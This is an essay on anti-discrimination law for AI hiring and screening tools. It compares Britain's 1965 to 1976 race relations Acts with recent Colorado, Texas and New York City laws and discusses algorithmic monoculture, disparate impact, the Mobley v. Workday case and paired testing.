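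The remaining argument for an exemption is the cost of compliance. Cost is a reasonable argument for reducing small operators' paperwork, and the precedent is the concession that small employers received from 1968 to 1972. But it is a weak argument for letting them discriminate, because they can usually obey a ban without paying a consultant.

### One boarding house and a thousand firms

This example uses invented figures to show what changes when exempt businesses share a tool. A boarding house has six rooms, and each falls vacant once a year. Ten people ask about each vacancy, and 15 per cent of the 60 enquirers are black. If the landlady refuses every black enquirer, she turns away nine people a year because of their race.

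In a hypothetical case, 1,000 firms with fewer than 50 staff each are exempt from assessing their software, and all screen applicants with the same developer's tool. Each firm receives 200 applications a year, 30 of them from black applicants. The tool passes 30 per cent of white applicants and 20 per cent of equally qualified black applicants.

At each firm, the tool passes six black applicants a year instead of the nine who would pass at the white rate. Across all 1,000 firms, it rejects 3,000 more black applicants a year than it would at that rate.

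Calling the tool 333 times worse than the landlady would be unfair, because the 1965 exclusion covered every boarding house for long-term residents in Great Britain, and prejudice was common enough that a black lodger could be refused at one house after another. A better comparison would count all those houses too, and the total might well exceed 3,000.

The more useful difference is that thousands of landladies each made their own decisions, while the 1,000 firms all use the same scoring rule. The law had to persuade or deter the landladies individually. The developer can close the gap at every firm by correcting the rule, but the gap will remain if nobody checks the rule because each firm is small enough to be exempt.

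Sharing a tool also makes it more likely that every firm will reject the same person. Suppose a black applicant tries ten of the firms. If each firm judges her independently and passes 20 per cent of people like her, the chance that all ten reject her is about 11 per cent. If all ten use the same score with the same pass mark, they all make the same decision, and the chance that all ten reject her is 80 per cent. Real cases will fall between these two figures, because firms advertise different jobs and set different pass marks.

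Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same ranking algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. The firms all miss the same good candidates, whom some of them might have hired if they had judged separately.

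That result is about the quality of hiring and doesn't depend on any assumption about race. Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues studied something closer to the applicant's problem in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They measured how often every system in a group fails the same person, compared with how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data failed the same people more often.

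Connor Toups and colleagues then examined commercial systems for text, images and speech in *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). In the 11 datasets they used, some people got a wrong result from every available system, and improving a single system rarely made this less common. On images of skin conditions, they also found racial disparities in the pattern of shared errors that did not appear among human doctors. None of these systems screened job applicants, so the study shows that the problem exists in commercial products but not how large it is in hiring.

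Lawmakers drafting an exemption cannot assume that firms with different suppliers are independent either, because the suppliers may build on the same language model or on models that make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and included a CV-screening test. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

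### Staff numbers as a measure of harm

In 1965 the size of premises limited the harm that discrimination could do. The owner of a house with six rooms could turn away only the people who came asking for those rooms. Headcount was a rougher guide to the potential harm, but an employer with ten staff could not reject many applicants, because somebody had to read their letters.

Software breaks the connection between a company's staff size and the number of people it affects. An online lender with 30 employees can decide 200,000 loan applications a year, and a tenant-screening company with 12 can score applicants for a whole city's landlords. Both would have met the staff limit in Colorado's 2024 relief. The lender could have claimed that relief as a deployer if it bought its model and met the other conditions, but the screening company could not because it is a developer.

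A limit based on how many people a system assesses each year would fit the harm better. California's threshold of 100,000 consumers is a step in that direction, although it counts people whose data a business trades rather than people it makes decisions about. Such a limit would still exempt the 1,000 firms that each assess only 200 people a year. To cover them, the statute has to count everyone a tool assesses across all its users, which only the developer can do.

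### The case for relief, and duties on the developer

*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) reports that critics said Colorado's first AI Act would put a disproportionate burden on smaller companies. This complaint helped to bring about the Act's repeal. The Act already excused deployers with fewer than 50 staff from its heaviest paperwork, so the complaint was most persuasive for firms just above that limit and for small developers, who got no such relief.

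A better argument than cost for exempting small firms is that their assessments would be nearly worthless. In the illustration, six of 30 black applicants and 51 of 170 white applicants pass at each firm. With so few applicants, that gap could easily be chance. A small firm also cannot inspect the model and has no staff who would know what to look for. It would probably pay somebody for an assessment that repeats the developer's description of the product.

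A heavy duty might also lead small firms to stop using software. Owners would go back to reading applications themselves. They might be more biased than the tool, and they would certainly keep fewer records. Discrimination could rise or fall depending on the owner and the tool, so a legislature should not assume that reducing automation will make decisions fairer.

These are good reasons not to ask a 20-person firm for an impact assessment, but they don't justify having no assessment at all. The developer in the illustration can combine 200,000 results, enough that a gap of ten percentage points could not be chance. One test would serve all 1,000 firms, so even a more thorough test costing $100,000 would come to $100 per firm.

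This would also be easier for officials. Colorado budgeted $46,190 for the first financial year of its 2026 law and assumed that the Department of Law would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days' work a week. One person working those hours can perhaps read the test results of a few dozen developers, but cannot supervise every small employer in the state.

Colorado's two laws only partly make this exchange. Under the 2024 Act, a small deployer had to pass on any comparable impact assessment it had received from the developer, but as the clause reads, a deployer that had received none still kept its relief. The 2026 law requires developers to give deployers instructions for use and a description of the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. It does not require them to test whether the tool passes different groups at different rates, so a developer that has never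 looked for such a gap has no known gap to report.

A drafter can fix this by exempting a deployer under the limit from the assessment duty only if the developer of its tool has tested the tool on pooled results and published the outcome. A small firm that chose an untested tool would have to do the assessment itself. Small firms would then have a reason to ask about testing before they bought a tool, which would give developers a reason to test. The developer's size should not matter, since a company with five staff can sell to 1,000 employers.

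Even the smallest deployer must keep some duties, because only the deployer can carry them out. The firm sets the pass mark, and a tool that treats two groups alike at a mark of 50 may not do so at 80. The firm also knows whether it is using a tool built for warehouse jobs to choose a bookkeeper. It should have to follow the developer's instructions, tell applicants which tool it used, keep the scores and results, and send them to the developer for testing. The software can do most of this. If the firm trains the tool on its own past hiring, it should lose the relief, as it would have under Colorado's 2024 Act, because the developer's test no longer applies to the tool the firm is using.

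The 1968 Act offers a model for cases where small firms mainly need time to prepare. In October 2026, while Colorado's detailed rules were still in draft, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, or else a grace period or staged dates (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The state had offered only a statement that the Attorney General would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Under the 1968 Act, small employers and the people they turned away could both read in the statute how long the exemption would last. If a legislature wants to give small deployers longer to prepare, it should likewise write the end date into the statute, so that the relief ends unless the legislature is persuaded to renew it.

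## Deciding what counts as discrimination and who answers for it

Whether a business covered by the 1965 Act had discriminated depended on its reason for refusing someone. A pub landlord discriminated if, on the ground of "colour, race, or ethnic or national origins", he refused or neglected to serve someone in the same way and on the same terms as other members of the public.

When Soskice introduced the Bill in May 1965, he told the Commons that the magistrate would have to decide whether the landlord's "real motive" was to keep black people out or was something personal to the customer, such as bad behaviour (Hansard). In July, after the government had dropped the criminal penalty, Soskice still said the test depended on what the landlord was thinking. He aimed the Bill at the landlord who said to himself, "I do not like people of that colour". The landlord did not have to tell the customer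 his reason.

An exchange in July showed that "motive" was not quite the right word. Richard Sharples, a Conservative MP who spoke for the licensed trade, asked whether a landlord could keep separate bars for different races to prevent fights. Soskice replied that a bar open to the public had to be open to people of every origin (Hansard). A landlord who separated his customers by race would therefore break the law even if he disliked none of them and only wanted to prevent fights.

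Sharples also asked about notices outside pubs. Soskice said that "No coaches" was lawful, because coaches carried people of all races, but that "No gypsies" was risky, because a court might decide that Gypsies shared a common origin. Sharples also mentioned "No hop pickers", which Soskice did not discuss. Many Gypsies picked hops, so that notice could have kept most of them out without naming them. On Soskice's test it was lawful whatever its effect, unless the landlord was using "hop pickers" as another name for Gypsies.

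### The barman and the licensee

The clause applied to the proprietor, the manager and anyone who worked in the place. Sharples asked what would happen if a barman in a large pub turned black customers away without the licensee's knowledge. Soskice thought it "absolutely impossible" that a court would grant an injunction against that licensee, even if the barman had done it many times. The court had to find that the licensee was likely to persist, and Soskice reasoned that nobody could be likely to persist in something he did not know about.

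The Bill's wording gave the licensee less protection than Soskice's assurance suggests. It referred to conduct by the defendant "by himself or by his servants or agents", so the barman's refusals would count as the licensee's. The assurance rested entirely on the need to show that the conduct would continue. In a pub it probably did little harm, because the Attorney General could take the barman himself to court. The conciliation committee would also have told the licensee about the complaint long before a judge heard it.

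### Software has no motive

Neither answer works well for the warehouse employer with 2,000 applications. The screening tool calculates each score from a formula, which has no motive. The employer's staff may be happy to hire black workers, and the developer's engineers may never have thought about race. If so, race was nobody's reason, in Soskice's sense, for rejecting the black applicant who scored 61, even if his postcode lost him the points he needed.

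The postcode acts as a proxy, meaning that it partly stands in for race. Proxies can be hard to anticipate. Krupiy's *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010* (2024) describes an experiment in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models sentences in African American dialect and in standard English. The models rated a speaker who said "she been pulling" as less intelligent than one who said "she's been pulling". A developer who deleted race, names and postcodes from every application could therefore still leave a proxy for race in the applicants' own sentences.

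Soskice's reasoning about the licensee also fails. He assumed that conduct would not continue without the knowledge of the person in charge, but a screening tool applies the same formula to every application until somebody changes it, whatever the employer knows. Even after a complaint, the employer may be unable to find out what happened. The licensee could ask his barman, but the employer may have no right under its contract to examine the formula, and its staff might not understand it even if they could examine it.

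There is also no employee, like the barman, to hold responsible, because the software is not a person and the company that built it does not work for the employer. A statute that copied the 1965 Act's list of the people it covered, and Soskice's view of knowledge, would often leave nobody liable.

### Indirect discrimination

US courts dealt with rules that had no visible discriminatory motive long before employers used AI. The Duke Power Company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that such requirements were unlawful whatever the employer intended, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*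 (2026) recounts. In 1991, Congress wrote the rule into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

In Britain the 1968 Act had widened the law's coverage but still asked only whether race was the ground for the treatment. UK Parliament's *Race Relations Act 1976* (1976) added indirect discrimination. A person discriminated indirectly against someone if all of the following were true:

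- He applied a requirement or condition to that person that he applied, or would apply, equally to people outside that person's racial group.
- The proportion of the group who could comply was "considerably smaller" than the proportion of other people who could.
- He could not show that the requirement was justifiable irrespective of race.
- It was to the person's detriment because he or she could not comply.

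The definition did not mention intention or knowledge. Whoever imposed the requirement had to justify it on non-racial grounds. An employer could not, for example, cite its customers' preference for white staff.

In *Perera v Civil Service Commission* (1983), the Court of Appeal read "requirement or condition" narrowly, to mean an absolute bar. A selection board could count a candidate's limited experience in Britain against him without breaking the rule, so long as other strengths could make up for it. Under that reading, an AI tool could have deducted five points for a postcode, although an applicant could still have challenged its pass mark. The Equality Act 2010 uses the wider phrase "provision, criterion or practice", which covers both the deduction and the pass mark.

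A later case, *Essop v Home Office* (2017), matters even more for software that nobody fully understands. The Home Office required civil servants to pass a test before promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40 per cent of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could find out why. The Supreme Court held that the candidates had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered the same disadvantage, but they did not have to explain the reason for it. By the same reasoning, an applicant who challenges a screening tool does not have to explain how its formula produces a gap between groups.

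### A worked example

Suppose 100 white and 100 black people apply to one warehouse, and the tool passes everyone who scores 70 or more. Sixty white applicants and 40 black applicants pass, so the selection rates are 60 and 40 per cent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.67.

US agencies have long compared this ratio with four-fifths, or 0.8. This threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to pass 48 black applicants to reach 0.8, eight more than it did.

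The ratio can mislead in small groups. If six of ten white applicants and four of ten black applicants pass, the ratio is again 0.67. But if every applicant had an even chance of passing, whatever their race, a gap of two or more people would occur about half the time. With 100 people in each group, a gap of 20 or more would occur less than once in 100 times.

It can also hide a large gap when most people pass. If the tool passes 98 of 100 white applicants and 80 of 100 black applicants, the ratio is 0.82, which is above the line, even though the tool rejects black applicants at ten times the rate of white applicants.

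The British Acts set no threshold, so a court would decide whether the difference between the 60 and the 40 was large enough to matter. An AI fairness statute could sensibly use the four-fifths ratio, together with a test of whether the difference could be due to chance, to decide when a business must investigate its tool. Making the ratio the definition of discrimination would be a mistake, because a developer could then stop improving a tool as soon as its ratio reached 0.81.

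### Justifying the difference

If the gap is large enough, the employer has to justify the rule that produced it. In Britain today, it must show that the rule is a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Under Title VII, it must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that there is a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

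Suppose the black applicants in the example scored lower mainly because fewer of them had a forklift licence. The employer can probably justify the difference if new workers drive forklifts from their first day, but justifying it will be harder if the employer trains every recruit to drive one anyway.

If the gap came from postcodes, the employer might argue that people who live nearby arrive on time. A court would probably ask why the employer did not use each applicant's travel time instead. Suppose the developer removes postcodes for all applicants, and the tool passes 52 white and 48 black applicants, who are just as punctual and productive as those it passed before. The employer would then struggle to argue that it needed the postcodes.

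Evidence that the tool is accurate may not be enough, because the tool may accurately predict something other than job performance. The warehouse tool could predict prejudiced employers' choices very well and still be poor at finding good staff. To justify the gap, the employer needs evidence of how well people do the work, such as attendance or packing errors.

### When a proxy is direct discrimination

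An applicant in Britain has a strong reason to argue that an employer's tool discriminates directly, because the employer can justify indirect race discrimination but cannot justify direct race discrimination by showing that the tool is useful or accurate.

British courts no longer look for the sort of motive Soskice described. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people who had reached the state pension age swim free. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay, because the pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men. The council wanted to help pensioners and had no hostility to men. The House of Lords still found direct sex discrimination, because the council had used a criterion that itself treated men and women differently.

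The courts have also accepted that some proxies are close enough to a protected characteristic to count. Krupiy discusses *Preddy v Bull* (2013), in which a hotel let double rooms only to married couples at a time when same-sex couples could not marry. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd* (2018), the Supreme Court explained that the proxy and the protected characteristic must be "indissociable", and that some connection between them is not enough. The court thought it unwise to define how close they must be.

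Hilde Weerts and colleagues, whose 2024 work Krupiy describes, suggest applying this to AI by measuring how well a piece of data predicts a person's race, and then how much the tool relies on that data. They conclude that a tool can discriminate directly if it infers race from a postcode and uses the inference.

That argument is likely to fail against a tool that penalises an ordinary postcode. If 70 of the 100 people in a postcode are black, the penalty also hits 30 people who are not, and it misses black applicants who live elsewhere. The argument should do better against a tool that combines postcode, school, surname and dialect into a proxy that matches race almost perfectly. Even then, a court might insist on the exact match that pension age and marriage provided.

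Krupiy also reports a deeper objection from Sandra Wachter. Direct discrimination requires treatment "because of" race, but AI tools work from correlations, so a decision may have no causal link to the applicant's race. Krupiy concludes that Parliament should amend the definitions. Until it does or a court rules, a British applicant would be wise to claim both direct and indirect discrimination.

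### The tests in AI laws

Legislators writing AI laws have made different choices about the test and about who is liable. The table sets them beside the British Acts.

| Law | Test | Who can be liable |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 Act | Race as the reason for the treatment | Proprietor, manager or employee |
| 1976 Act | Race as the reason, or an unjustified effect | Whoever applied the rule, their employer, and anyone who knowingly helped |
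| Texas | Intent to discriminate | Developer and deployer |
| Illinois | Discriminatory effect | Employer |
| Colorado, 2024 | Unlawful difference in treatment or impact | Developer and deployer, if they did not take reasonable care |
| Colorado, 2026 | Whatever existing discrimination law provides | Developer and deployer, according to fault |

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which requires intent, is the closest to Soskice's test. Under the Act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to demonstrate intent, so the gap between 60 and 40 in the example would not prove a violation. The gap might support other evidence, such as an email in which an engineer proposed a filter to keep black applicants out.

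Colorado's 2024 Act defined "algorithmic discrimination" to include both unequal treatment and unequal impact. The 2026 law does not use the concept and, as Alston & Bird noted, imposes no duty to avoid such discrimination. Whether a tool unlawfully discriminates in Colorado now depends on older laws such as the state's Anti-Discrimination Act. This avoids two definitions that might conflict, but any weakening of those laws will also weaken protection against discrimination by AI.

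### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The stated reason was that the risk of liability made employers practise racial balancing, as Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then dropped the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

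The government went further on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII was unconstitutional. Its opinion covered the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths figure. NT Lakis (2026) reported that the federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July. The EEOC has sent its own proposal to withdraw the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

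The Justice Department's opinion does not change Title VII, and private claims and state-law claims remain available, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. New York and New Jersey have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. A rejected applicant can still sue over a hiring tool's discriminatory effect, but a federal agency is unlikely to bring the case.

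### The case for an intent standard

T. Elliot Gaiser, who wrote the opinion, makes the constitutional argument for an intent standard that the law guarantees equal treatment and not equal outcomes, according to Manatt's *DOJ*, a law firm's summary. An employer that applies one pass mark to everyone treats everyone alike, even if 60 people pass in one group and 40 in another.

Fear of liability for the 40 could also lead a developer to treat people differently because of their race, for example by adding a few points to every black applicant's score until the ratio reached 0.8. Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores in this way in 1991. Employers have faced the same problem without software. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few black firefighters had done well, and the Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the city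 had discriminated against those who passed.

An intent standard may also seem fairer. Most people would not call it racist for an employer to buy a popular hiring tool and follow the instructions, with no idea that the tool favoured white applicants.

These are serious objections to a law that requires equal results, but neither the 1976 Act nor Title VII does. Both let an employer keep a rule that produces a gap if the employer can justify it. A developer can also reduce the gap without changing anyone's score because of their race. The developer in the example removed postcodes for all 200 applicants.

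The Office of Legal Counsel treats disparate impact as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination", as quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). In its view, statistics should lead to liability only if they strongly suggest intent. That test could work for a pub landlord. If he serves 60 of 100 white customers and 40 of 100 equally well-behaved black ones, the most likely explanation is prejudice. The same figures from a screening tool may reflect only old hiring records, so they are much weaker evidence of what anybody intended.

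An intent standard also does little about a developer that knows its tool has a discriminatory effect, because US courts have held that knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. A company could measure the effect, decide that fixing it would cost too much and keep selling the tool without having intended to discriminate. For these reasons the effect test is better for automated decisions, with an intent rule like Texas's added for deliberate cases.

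The fairness argument is better suited to deciding what the employer should pay. Under the 1976 Act, an employer could lose an indirect discrimination case without intending any harm, but it did not have to pay damages if it proved that it had not meant to treat the claimant unfavourably on racial grounds. A legislature worried about innocent deployers could copy that rule and still require them to correct their tools.

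### Mobley v. Workday

The main American case on whether a developer can be sued began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday rather than the employers he had applied to. Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and got none of them. One employer rejected him at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Another turned him down for a job that he said matched the contract work he was already doing for it.

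Workday argued that the discrimination laws did not cover it because it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024). Federal law counts an employer's agents as employers. A company that employers entrust with rejecting applicants can be their agent, whether it uses people or software. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter applicants by age would not be an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

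Lin had tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically black college, and the employers who buy it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would have to know before anyone could sue them for intentional discrimination. Lin pointed out that if the vendor were not liable as an agent either, it seemed that nobody would be. The employers in her example are in the position of Soskice's licensee. The Texas law would cover that vendor, which is probably the most useful thing an intent rule does.

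The order also shows how much depends on the legal test. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts to show that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, but she allowed his claims that the tools had a discriminatory effect to go ahead on the same facts.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed Mobley to represent applicants aged 40 or over nationwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). About 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software, according to court filings cited in Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

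In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability, but she held that California law makes a company directly liable for its own part in hiring (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). A few weeks earlier, Workday had won a ruling that legal privilege protected its bias-testing data (Law360, 2026, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

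In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal at once against her decision that job applicants can bring age discrimination claims based on effect. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that they cannot. The two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Workday denies discriminating and says that its technology considers only qualifications. So far, one federal trial judge has allowed applicants to sue a developer, but the case has not established that Workday's tools discriminated. An appeals court could still disagree with Lin that a developer can be sued as an employer's agent.

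### Knowledge and reasonable steps

A drafter can write the rule on liability into the statute instead of leaving it to the law of agency. The 1976 Act had already done this, dropping Soskice's assurance to licensees. It treated anything an employee did at work as done by the employer too, "whether or not it was done with the employer's knowledge or approval". An employer, such as a licensee whose barman discriminated, had a defence if it had taken such steps as were reasonably practicable to prevent the discrimination.

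That defence covers the acts of employees, and a screening tool is not an employee. An employer that rejects people for scoring below 70 is itself applying the pass mark, so under the 1976 definition it would have to justify the result even if it had chosen the tool carefully. This is hard on the employer but fair to the applicant, who did not choose the tool and has no contract with its developer.

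British law is weaker against developers. The 1976 Act made a person liable for "knowingly" helping someone else to discriminate, and the Equality Act 2010 has a similar rule. A developer that has never tested its tool can say it did not know the tool discriminated, so such rules give developers a reason not to look for discrimination. Mobley met the same obstacle under California law in 2024, when Lin dismissed his original claim that Workday had aided discrimination, partly because Mobley had not alleged that Workday knew its customers were breaking that law.

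### Dividing liability

Colorado's 2026 law requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to their responsibility in cases under the state's existing discrimination laws (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, 2026). The developer is generally liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, documented or advertised, and the tool materially influenced the decision. The deployer remains responsible for its own actions. Neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

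Suppose the warehouse tool passes 80 white and 78 black applicants at a pass mark of 50, but 60 and 40 at a pass mark of 70. Most of the fault is the employer's if the developer recommended 50 in its instructions and the employer chose 70 to save reading time, but the developer's if it supplied the tool with the mark already set at 70. To divide the fault, the court needs to know what the instructions contained, who set the mark and what each company knew about the gap between white and black applicants. The statute should therefore require both companies to keep records of these facts.

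Dividing liability can also leave the applicant with less than the full award. Suppose a court awards $30,000 and puts 70 per cent of the fault on a developer that has gone out of business. If each company owes only its own share, the applicant gets only $9,000, from the employer. The statute can prevent this by letting the applicant recover the full amount from either company, which can then claim back the other's share. The employer would bear the risk that the developer goes bankrupt, but it is better placed than the applicant to check the developer's finances or insist on insurance before buying the tool.

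## Finding discrimination that its victims cannot see

Rules on liability do not help an applicant who never learns that a tool treated her differently. The 1965 Act left victims to find that out for themselves. A conciliation committee could act only on a complaint from the person refused or from someone with that person's written authority. The Board could not open a case itself either. If a whole town knew that a pub operated a colour bar, but none of the people it had turned away complained, the Board could not investigate. In 1968 Parliament gave the Board the power to investigate without a complaint.

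### Complaints about pubs and complaints about jobs

Hansard records Lord Wade's description of the procedure to the Lords in June 1967. A conciliation officer interviewed the complainant and any witnesses, then tried to interview the person accused. Two committee members considered the officer's report and decided whether there was a case to answer. The Board reported that it had "not in fact proved difficult" to establish whether discrimination had taken place.

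That was probably because most of the complaints within its powers were about pubs, where a customer could see how the landlord treated other people and might have friends with him who could give evidence.

A worker who asked for a job at a factory gate knew much less. If the receptionist told him the vacancy was filled, he could not tell whether the next white caller would get the same answer. The manager might not know either, because, as Stonham noted, in the worst examples PEP had collected, the person who turned skilled workers away was usually a receptionist, a typist, a doorman or at most a foreman. The 1965 Act did not cover jobs, so the Board did not have to solve this problem until the 1968 Act took effect.

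Waiting for complaints also makes it easy to mistake a lack of complaints for a lack of discrimination. Lord Aberdare noticed in the same debate that the Board had received no complaints from Wales and assumed, perhaps not quite seriously, that Wales was therefore blameless. Wales may have had little discrimination, but there could also have been no complaints because few people there had heard of the Board or because few immigrants lived there.

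### The PEP survey

Mark Bonham Carter recalled in the London Review of Books that Roy Jenkins agreed to let the Board recommend a wider law in its first annual report but asked for evidence that discrimination was common in jobs, housing and services. The Board and the National Committee for Commonwealth Immigrants, an official advisory body, commissioned PEP to find out whether it was, and the Rowntree Trust paid for the research.

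The survey company Research Services did the work using three methods. W. W. Daniel wrote up the results in a book, which was reviewed in the World Socialist Movement's *Book review*.

The first method was a survey of 974 immigrants from the West Indies, India, Pakistan and Cyprus. Thirty-six per cent reported discrimination in employment. The rest included people who did not believe it happened, were unsure, had only heard about it from others, or had not put themselves in a position to experience it. People with English school-leaving or trade qualifications were among the groups that reported the most discrimination.

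That last result would be odd if poor English or a lack of skills explained the refusals. PEP argued that many immigrants lived in ways that kept them away from possible discrimination. As they gained qualifications and raised their expectations, they applied for jobs they had not tried for before, and employers turned them down. This also helps to explain a figure that Stonham quoted as good news later in the debate, according to Hansard. When interviewed, 94 per cent of the 974 had jobs, compared with 75 per cent before they came to Britain. A man who applies only to factories known to hire West Indians may be in work all his life and never be refused by the factories that do not hire them.

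The second method was to interview people in a position to discriminate, including employers, landlords and estate agents. Aberdare told the Lords that head offices generally had a policy against discrimination, but that things were different on the shop floor and among local landladies. Many interviewees blamed other people's prejudice. Employers feared that promoting black staff would antagonise white staff, and one landlord said that a black tenant "would look bad with the neighbours", according to an April 1967 press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

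The third method was the paired test, in which people who are alike except in race approach the same decision-maker. PEP used three testers: a white Englishman, a white immigrant from Hungary and a black immigrant from the West Indies. A landlord who accepted only the Englishman might have objected to foreigners in general, but if he also accepted the Hungarian and refused only the West Indian, the most likely reason was colour.

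| Field | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Applied to firms that immigrants in the survey had accused of discrimination | PEP concluded that immigrants' own reports understated the problem |
| Renting a home | Enquired about 60 properties advertised for rent | In 45 cases the landlord rejected the black tester or asked him for more rent |
| Motor insurance | Sought cover in 20 tests | In 17 cases the insurer refused the black tester or quoted him a higher premium |

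The need for the tests was clearest in insurance. A driver who received a quotation had no reason to suspect it, because he did not see the price the company would have given a white driver with the same car, so it would have been no use asking him whether he had experienced discrimination. The West Indian tester could detect it only because the Englishman had asked for the same cover.

PEP's main conclusion was that discrimination was more extensive than immigrants believed. Heath's *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market* calls the experiment the first of its kind in the world and credits it with helping lead to the 1968 Act.

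### Stonham's objection

Stonham accepted that the interviewers had been very careful, but he doubted what PEP had inferred from the job tests, because the testers had visited only firms that immigrants had already named as discriminating. These firms were not a representative sample of British industry. He compared this to investigating the business methods of bankrupts, where one would find many bad payers but learn little about business in general.

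He was right that the job tests could not show what proportion of employers discriminated. PEP had designed them only to check whether people who reported discrimination were mistaken, so it made sense to test the firms they had accused. If the accusations had been wrong, the West Indian tester should have done about as well as the Englishman.

But the objection has more force against PEP's further claim, that the 36 per cent was too low. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers visited 40 accused firms and caught 30 of them discriminating. That would show that most of the accusations were sound, but not that other firms, which nobody had accused, were discriminating without their applicants' knowledge. To prove that the figure was too low, PEP needed tests at those other firms. Its better evidence was the number of people who had avoided the risk by applying only where they expected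 a welcome. Stonham disputed this too, arguing that someone who applied to a firm known to take black workers had been treated fairly and should be counted that way.

The objection does not apply to the housing tests, because the testers found the properties through advertisements. If the 60 properties were typical of those advertised, the true rate of discrimination against a black applicant was probably between about 63 and 84 per cent. A regulator that wants to know whether complaints are justified and how common discrimination is should test both the businesses people have accused and others chosen at random.

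### Tests by campaigners

Like PEP, the Campaign Against Racial Discrimination tested for discrimination. It set up a Complaints and Testing Committee in 1966, partly to increase the number of complaints to the Board. According to Bourne, black and white students in its Summer Project went to factory gates and looked for housing, and the campaign compared how they were treated.

Campaigners choose their targets to prove a point, so their results are a worse guide than PEP's to how common discrimination was. Those results can still be good evidence about a particular factory. One pair of visits may mislead, because the last vacancy might have been filled in the hour between the black and white students' visits. If the white student goes first next time and the black student still hears that the job has gone, that explanation becomes less likely.

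Most of what the students tested was outside the Act, so even a perfect test of it could not lead to an injunction. The tests were useful as evidence for changing the law. A drafter who also wants campaigners' tests to lead to cases should let the regulator open an investigation based on a test, even when the testers did not really want the job.

### New York City's bias audits

A rejected applicant cannot see whether a screening tool treated other applicants better. New York City's Local Law 144 tries to make up for this by making some figures about the tool public. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an independent auditor must audit the tool for bias every year, comparing its selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates in a notice which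 qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

Employers must give candidates the notice at least ten business days before using the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The notice must also explain how to request a different selection process, although the employer generally does not have to provide one.

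Local Law 144 does not set a standard that a tool must meet in the audit. An employer could publish figures showing that its tool selected black applicants at half the rate of white ones, far below the four-fifths guideline, and keep using it without breaking that law. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and the published figures might help someone sue.

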